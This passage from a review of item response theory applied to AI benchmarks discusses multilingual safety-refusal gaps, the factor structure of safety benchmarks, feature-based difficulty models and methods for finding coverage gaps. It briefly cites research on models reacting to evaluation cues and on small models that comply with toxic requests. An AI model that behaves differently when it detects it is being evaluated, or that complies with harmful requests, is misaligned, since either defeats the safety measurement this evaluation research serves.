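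Bad translations can still have a large effect on the few items that have them. Requests that the native speakers rated as poorly translated had an average gap of 0.58 logits, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. Only 40 of the 945 translations they rated (4%) were that poor, so poor translation can't explain much of the overall variance. Zhang and colleagues also found six severe mistranslations among the items with the largest gaps. In some of these, the translated request is innocent, so a helpful answer isn't evidence of how the model handles the original.

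One mistranslated item also distorts the results for categories of harm. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for requests about theft average 4.02 logits, but seven of them come from a single request containing a slang term that translators got wrong in at least one language. Without those seven, the average for theft is about 2.1, close to the 2.17 for discrimination. Theft then no longer fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that gaps are concentrated in physical kinds of harm, though weapons, at 2.70, still does.

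A regression on language and category of harm, the most direct attempt to explain the gaps, accounts for only 8.2% of their variance. Gaps estimated from separate halves of the data correlate at 0.90, so measurement error is not the main reason the regression explains so little. Something about the individual requests that these two features don't capture makes them harder in particular languages. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Mismatch is a plausible feature to code, but the speakers examined only extreme cases, so we don't know how often it occurs in well-translated requests without gaps.

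Disagreement between judges correlates only weakly with the gaps overall (about 0.10), but it is more of a concern for the largest ones. Among the 100 largest gaps, three AI judges disagreed about whether a response was safe in 17.7% of cases, compared with 9.8% for the rest. With 2,475 gaps to estimate, some will also be large by chance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a study of the HarmBench benchmark, guards against this by simulating 5,000 response matrices without any differential item functioning and using the largest simulated values to decide which items to flag.

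### Predicting responses in a new language

The full model predicts a held-out random fifth of the responses well, with an AUC of 0.940. Without the request-specific gaps, the AUC is 0.888. Predicting only from a table of how often models responded safely to each request in each language gives an AUC of 0.896.

When Zhang and colleagues held out a whole language, the AUC was 0.875 with or without the gaps, because a request's gap in a language can't be estimated without responses in that language. The result shows that requests that are hard in nine languages tend to be hard in the tenth. The item response model may not be needed to find this out. The baselines that depend on the language fell to 0.5, and each configuration's average gave 0.701, but the comparison left out the obvious alternative, each request's average over the other nine languages.

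For a new family of models, the simple table had a higher AUC than the item response model (0.863 against 0.834). The item response model's advantage in this case is that its parts can be interpreted.

### Translating only part of a request

Zhou and colleagues went further and translated two parts of each request separately. In a harmless request such as "write a summary of the city's parking rules", the first part would be "write a summary" and the second would be the parking rules. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each of 190 harmful requests. They then compared versions in which only the first part or only the second was in another language.

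In three of the four comparisons on Gemini and DeepSeek, the refusal rate differed by about 5.3 percentage points between the two versions, and in the fourth by 0.5. None of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For Mistral Small 4, which the researchers added later, the difference in Spanish was 13.7 points and remained significant. For GPT-5.4-mini, which refused nearly everything, both differences were below 2 points.

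So for at least one model, a feature that records only whether a prompt contains Spanish would miss the effect of which part is in Spanish. We can't tell whether this effect comes from the translated part's role or its length, since the second part is usually longer. The result is also limited to requests that passed every check in all nine versions. Only 190 of the 300 sampled requests did, including none of the 45 about copyright.

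### One kind of safety or three?

Zhang and colleagues model each AI system as having a single level of safety, as do Spagliardi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could produce the correlations between items. On MultiJail, the first factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the second, well above their threshold of 3. On XSafety, the ratio was only 3.3, so they call the evidence borderline.

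*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reaches a different conclusion, using data from 134 models on eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider at least two factors well established, but the third is less certain because some statistical criteria favor two.

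The results probably disagree mainly because the benchmarks cover different ranges of behavior. MultiJail tests only whether models decline harmful requests, while the eight benchmarks also test truthfulness and willingness to answer harmless requests. The results are more alike where the eight benchmarks' content resembles MultiJail's. For example, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89.

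A single factor, strictness, is enough to represent the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. As strictness rises, a model becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to answer harmless ones. In a fit with only one factor, the OR-Bench-Hard items did load in the opposite direction from the items of the refusal benchmarks. Because such a scale measures strictness, a high value isn't always good.

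The scoring methods may also have contributed to the three factors. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use a language model judge. Both benchmarks in the contextual harm group look for fixed phrases, and the two in the truthfulness group use a classifier and a similarity score. One of the fixed-phrase benchmarks, AdvBench, is an ordinary set of harmful requests, so its content would place it with HarmBench. The groups therefore match the scoring methods at least as well as the content. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would show how much of the three-factor structure remains.

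The choice of models can matter too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 16 of the 61 configurations were Grok's, and half of those were much less robust than the rest. A gap this large between groups makes many items correlate and strengthens the first factor.

Explanatory models should use separate feature weights for different kinds of item. A feature such as "mentions a weapon" might make a harmful request easier to handle safely, because models react to signs of danger, and make a harmless one harder for the same reason. A single weight would average the two effects. Averages of benchmark scores have the same problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks raised the rank correlation between the average on 25 random items and the full average from 0.65 to 0.82.

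### Regressions on coded features

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and Spagliardi and colleagues estimate difficulty without using the items' features. Zhang and colleagues' model partly explains difficulty, because it includes language as a feature with its own effect, but it doesn't explain why some requests are harder than others in English.

*Lumen-bench* comes closest to an LLTM for safety. Bonás and colleagues wrote 108 scenarios in 11 ethical categories and presented each in five languages, with or without one of five sentences that put social pressure on the model. They also used two system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions. One asked the model to evaluate requests carefully and refuse unethical ones, and the other left this out. With 30 models, this made 194,400 trials. They then regressed harmful actions on all four features, with a separate constant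 for each of the 27 models that ever failed. These constants play the role of abilities, and the weights show how much each feature adds to the difficulty of acting safely:

| Change to the item | Added difficulty in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical instructions in the system prompt | 2.44 | 1.88 to 3.00 |
| Hindi instead of English | 1.00 | 0.46 to 1.53 |
| Spanish instead of English | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.73 |
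| Chinese instead of English | 0.37 | −0.36 to 1.10 |
| Portuguese instead of English | 0.20 | −0.25 to 0.66 |

The hardest and easiest ethical categories differed by 2.1 logits, and the most and least effective pressure sentences differed by 0.7. The developer's instructions mattered about as much as the subject of the request, even though they are the same for every scenario and a benchmark's list of items might not mention them.

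The category weights are less certain than their standard errors suggest, because the regression has no residual term for each scenario and the standard errors allow only for similarities among one model's responses. Each category has about ten scenarios. If scenarios vary with a standard deviation of 1 logit for reasons the features don't capture, the difference between two categories has a standard error of about 0.45 from this source alone. The largest differences would still be clear, but many of the smaller ones would not. This problem affects the weights for language, pressure and instructions less, because every scenario appears in every version.

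The regression also assumes that each feature has the same effect on all models, but the effect of Hindi varied between models. With the ethical instructions, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions 1.2% of the time in English and 40.2% in Hindi, a difference of about 4 logits. With the same instructions, 14 of the 30 models did worse in Hindi than in English, 4 did better, and 12 did equally well in both, mostly because they never failed in either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the scenarios and no bilingual person checked them systematically, so the language weights may partly reflect translation errors.

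*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports a similar regression with the opposite strength. It covers 23,874 responses by four models to 199 harmful prompts, with language, model and cues about evaluation as features. Its standard errors account for the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which was substantial (0.45). Here too, language had opposite effects on different models, and the pooled weights averaged them. Neither regression's weights were tested on new requests, so we don't know how well they would predict the difficulty of an item that no model has seen.

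Both studies describe the form of a request in more detail than its content. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) could help fill this gap. Its 300 requests cross ten topics with five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each request has two paraphrases. A regression on topic and level, with one residual for the request and another for the paraphrase, could show how much difficulty comes from what the user wants and how much from the wording. However, all the requests at the highest level come from AdvBench, so the estimated effect of that level would include any effect of AdvBench's style. Adding requests from other sources at the same level would fix this.

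## Can a difficulty model reveal what an evaluation fails to cover?

An evaluation can have thousands of items and still leave out something it is meant to test. It may have no items in some range of difficulty, or none with some combination of features, such as questions that ask for a total over a long document. Researchers need a different method to find each kind of gap, because items can cover every level of difficulty and still share the same few combinations of features.

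### Empty ranges of difficulty

Researchers can plot models and items together on the Rasch scale, in what psychometricians call a Wright map. If a test's items lie between −2 and 1 logits and three models lie at 0.5, 1.8 and 2.6, the plot shows that the two strongest models have no items near their ability.

A gap in the middle of the scale usually does less harm. If a model's ability is at the center of a 2-logit gap, the nearest items are 1 logit away, and each still provides about 80% as much information about that ability as a perfectly matched item.

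In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the item difficulties of 25 benchmarks. They estimated Rasch difficulties, rescaled them to run from 0 (easiest item) to 1 (hardest) in each benchmark, and measured the widest interval without items. In eight benchmarks, that interval covered at least a tenth of the range.

Six of those eight have 50 items or fewer, and small benchmarks have wide gaps by chance. If 30 difficulties were scattered at random, the widest gap would be about 0.14 on average. The three AIME mathematics exams, with 30 problems each, have gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a clearer case because its widest gap is 0.165, while random scattering would typically leave one of about 0.035. The rescaling also hides any gap above the hardest item, which is the gap that matters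 most for strong models. The hardest item is always at 1, so a benchmark can appear to have no gaps even if all its items are far too easy for the best models.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a benchmark can miss an improvement confined to one of its gaps, however often evaluators repeat the test. This worst case conflicts with the Rasch model they used to estimate the difficulties, which implies that an AI model that becomes more able does better on items of every difficulty, including those on either side of the gap. Real progress can be less uniform, as Meng and colleagues found for hard programming problems, but it seems unlikely to be confined exactly to a gap in the benchmark.

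### Empty combinations of features

To find missing combinations, evaluators can count the items in a table of input features by query features. Here are invented counts for a benchmark of 200 items:

| | Lookup | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Long document | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Chart | 25 | 14 | 1 |

No item requires finding a total across a long document. A Wright map might not show this, because hard questions about charts could have the same difficulty as the missing items. But an empty cell isn't always a gap, because some combinations of features make no sense, like four of the 48 in *EncQA*, and others may be irrelevant to the test's purpose.

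The feature weights give a first estimate of how hard the missing items would be. Suppose lookup in a short text has an average difficulty of −1.2 logits, a long document adds 0.9 and aggregation adds 1.5. If the evaluation has no items that require aggregation over a long document, their predicted average difficulty is −1.2 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 1.2. If item residuals have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of this prediction is about 0.3, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 1.8. Across that interval, an AI model with ability 2.0 would have a 55% to 80% chance of success on a missing item of average difficulty.

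But this interval is valid only if document length and aggregation don't interact, and the benchmark has no items that could test whether they do. If interactions between features like these typically have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, the standard error becomes √(0.3² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.85, and the interval widens to −0.5 to 2.9. The model's chance of success could then be anything from 29% to 92%. Testing more models on the existing 200 items would do little to narrow the interval. It would help more to write ten items for the empty cell and give them to enough models, because the items' average difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.32 whatever the size of the interaction.

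Real tasks have interactions of this sort. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, labeled items from 16 benchmarks, describing each input by its "background condition" and each query by the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form of the answer. On mathematics problems, their model did worse on several combinations of operations than one would expect from the effects of pairs of those operations.

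The labels for the form of the answer also prevented a wrong diagnosis. After further training, the model's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH fell by 47% because a mistake in the training setup had stopped it from learning when to end. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing. When Li and colleagues fixed the mistake without changing the training data, the score rose from 25.1 to 66.4. If their table had lacked a column for the form of the answer, they could have mistaken the drop for worse reasoning and looked for missing kinds of reasoning.

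### Features that nobody has coded

A difficulty model can reveal gaps only in features that someone has thought to code. If all 200 items in the table above are in English, the table has no cell for Hindi, not even an empty one. The residuals can't reveal the omission either, because they show what makes some existing items harder than others, and a feature that is the same for every item can't explain those differences.

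Researchers can get a longer list of features from inside a language model. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into thousands of concepts, each with an automatically written label. It measured how strongly the items of ten benchmarks activated each concept in Llama-3.1-8B. English football was among the most heavily covered concepts. The least covered included keeping professional boundaries when a user asks the assistant to role-play. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts, about 1%, altogether.

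It would be hard to find some of these by hand. But an AI judge considered only 5% to 35% of the Llama concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark, so somebody still has to decide which absences matter. Bohacek and colleagues also point out that their method can find gaps only for concepts in the autoencoder's list. A hand-coded list has the same limitation and is much shorter. Since the method measures what the text of an item activates, it may miss operations that a model needs only while working out the answer.

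### Weak areas within existing items

Other researchers use language models to describe what each item requires, then look for groups of items on which a model does badly. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) embeds these descriptions and repeatedly splits the items into clusters with similar descriptions, producing a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. A statistical test then identifies branches where the model's accuracy is clearly below a chosen threshold.

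On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships. Weak areas found on one set of items generally remained weak on new items from the same benchmark, and those found on MATH also remained weak on a separate set of college mathematics problems.

The method finds a model's weaknesses on existing items, so it won't find an empty cell. It also uses raw accuracy. The two accuracies differ by about 1.1 logits, and if the trigonometry questions are 1.1 logits harder for every model, GPT-4o mini has no particular weakness in trigonometry. Comparing the model's results with those predicted from its overall ability and the items' difficulties would show whether it has one.

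A model can also look weak in an area because of how responses are scored. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, Zeng and colleagues found a branch on which the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts in that branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

### Items that measure something other than their label

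A count of items can overstate coverage if the items don't measure what they are labeled as measuring. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) examines this with multidimensional item response theory, which gives each model several ability scores instead of one. It covers 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to measure general reasoning and ten meant to measure safety. Without using these categories, the method found two main dimensions that match them.

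The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with the two dimensions. Models that resist jailbreaks have low values on Ai2's safety dimension, so the last column reverses that dimension's signs to make higher values mean greater safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
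| WildJailbreak | Mostly harmful requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

An evaluator who counted BBQ's questions as safety items would overestimate how well the suite covers safety. The correlation means that BBQ adds little information about the kind of safety that the jailbreak benchmarks measure. It doesn't prove that BBQ tests reasoning, since more capable models may also have had more training against bias. Adding benchmarks can also fail to widen coverage because many safety benchmarks duplicate one another, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes.

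A single benchmark can also mix prompts that measure different things. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too often. Success on the harmful prompts depends mostly on the safety dimension, while success on the harmless ones is more closely related to general reasoning. The two sets belong in separate columns of a coverage table, because a high average could hide poor results on the harmless prompts.

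BenchMIRT predicted success or failure on held-out questions with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a baseline that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. That baseline ignores differences in question difficulty, so an ordinary Rasch model might achieve much of the same improvement. Ai2 cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

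*Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (April 2026) argues more generally that nobody can judge coverage from benchmark-level scores. One example is a set of 1,000 puzzles meant to test basic deduction, such as working out what Emily the wolf is afraid of. The puzzles formed three clusters based on how models performed, and these largely matched which animal was the correct answer. Models therefore differed partly in which animals they tended to name, which an average score for "deduction" would not show.

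The four main dimensions in MMLU-Pro seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than academic subjects. A table with columns for physics and psychology might therefore look complete even if both subjects lacked items requiring some kind of reasoning. The names of these dimensions are tentative, since GPT-5 suggested them and people revised them. This analysis requires responses to individual items, but those responses aren't enough to judge coverage because they can't show what no item tests.

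Some items also provide little information about the models under study. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran six Qwen3 models of increasing size 20 times on each item. On 62% of the items in PopQA, a set of factual questions, their fitted curve showed no improvement from the weakest model to the strongest. A cell with 50 such items may be little more informative than an empty one. The items may still be good but too hard or too easy for these six models, so evaluators should test other models on them before replacing them.

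### Questions that don't need the picture

Benchmarks with images have an important gap if too few of their items require both the image and the text. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, try to identify such items with a method called SRCoD. It first estimates from an item's content and correct answer whether the necessary information is in the image, in the text, in each of them separately, or only in the two together. It then adjusts this estimate using the responses of 14 models that were given each item with both parts, one part, or neither. Its statistical model of the responses resembles the one by Uebayashi and colleagues, but SRCoD also uses the content estimate, so its results don't depend entirely on which models took the test.

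To check the results, the researchers had people answer 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. They kept only items that most people could answer when shown the image, question and answer options. They then gave five people the image and options, and another five the question and options. An item counted as needing both the image and the question if most people failed with either one alone. Most people could answer a question about the color of a sidewalk without the image, since sidewalks are usually gray, so it did not count.

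SRCoD's labels matched people's on 61% of the items, compared with 56% for the method of Uebayashi and colleagues, 35% for the content estimate alone and 25% for guessing. The labels also held for models left out of the fit. When the researchers left out all Qwen or all Ministral models, on items SRCoD had labeled as needing both parts, those models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher with both parts than with the better single part.

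SRCoD improves modestly on the earlier method, but almost four in ten of its labels still disagree with people's. Some of those disagreements may be errors in the human labels, because people agreed only moderately about which items they could answer from one part. An evaluator could use SRCoD to estimate roughly how many items need both parts, but should have people check individual items before using them to fill a gap in coverage.

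### Writing items for the gaps

Once evaluators have found a gap, they can write items to fill it. Sun and colleagues use BenchFill to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. A language model rewrites existing items to bring their difficulty closer to the middle of a gap, and the researchers estimate each new item's difficulty by giving it to the models from the original analysis. The best attempts then serve as examples for the next round. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

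The chosen items were on average within 0.005 of the target on the scale from 0 to 1. BenchFill tries up to 128 versions for each gap and keeps the one whose measured difficulty is closest, so this result doesn't show that the language model could predict difficulty that accurately. Choosing the closest measurement also probably makes the match look better than it is, because the measurements contain chance errors. Sun and colleagues also had people review the items, since a wrong answer key could make an easy problem appear to fill a gap among the hard ones.

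*Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) uses a similar loop for tasks that a simulator can generate. A designer model picks the simulator's settings, the simulator produces problems, and a target model attempts them. The designer then adjusts the settings to bring the target model's score closer to a chosen value. This method also finds the right difficulty by trial and measurement, whereas the difficulty-conditioned generator of Truong and colleagues relies on predictions.

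Zeng et al. and Li et al. also generated new material for weak areas, but they used it to train models, not to test them. The training helped, and in the second study the model went from solving none of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 within 128 attempts to solving eight. This improvement suggests the weak areas were real, but it doesn't show whether new test items would have the predicted difficulty.

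None of these studies predicts the difficulty of an empty cell from feature weights, writes items for it, and compares their measured difficulty with the prediction. Cui and colleagues came closest by editing questions, but they tested whether a change made questions harder or easier, not by how much. Researchers could test such predictions fairly easily by hiding one filled cell of an existing benchmark, predicting its average difficulty from the others, and repeating this for every cell. The typical prediction error could then replace the 0.8 logits assumed in the calculation above.

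### A full table and real use

Filling every cell doesn't make an evaluation representative of real use. Suppose model A answers 90% of lookup questions and 50% of aggregation questions correctly, while model B answers 80% and 65%. If the evaluation has equal numbers of both, B scores higher, 72.5% to 70%. But if nine out of ten questions from actual users are lookups, A answers more of them correctly, 86% to 78.5%. Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of difficulty only when evaluators know nothing about where models are likely to differ, and their method can target any other spread.

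Evidence-centered design, a test-building approach that Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed, is a partial answer. Test designers start with the claim they want a score to support, decide what behavior would be evidence for it, and then write tasks that could produce that behavior. The claim determines which rows and columns the table needs. If a company wants to claim that a model can review long contracts, it needs questions about whole contracts, even if most current users ask about single clauses. Rare requests may need many items if mistakes on them would be serious. The company can still weight the results by how often each kind of request occurs to estimate average performance.

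Writing items to fill empty cells in a table of features improves a benchmark's proportions more than its realism. Those items may be tidier than real requests, which can combine a badly scanned contract, a vague question and a mistaken assumption. Evaluators can check for this by labeling a sample of real requests with the same features and comparing it with the benchmark. If models fail the real requests more often than the features predict, the table is probably missing a feature that affects difficulty.
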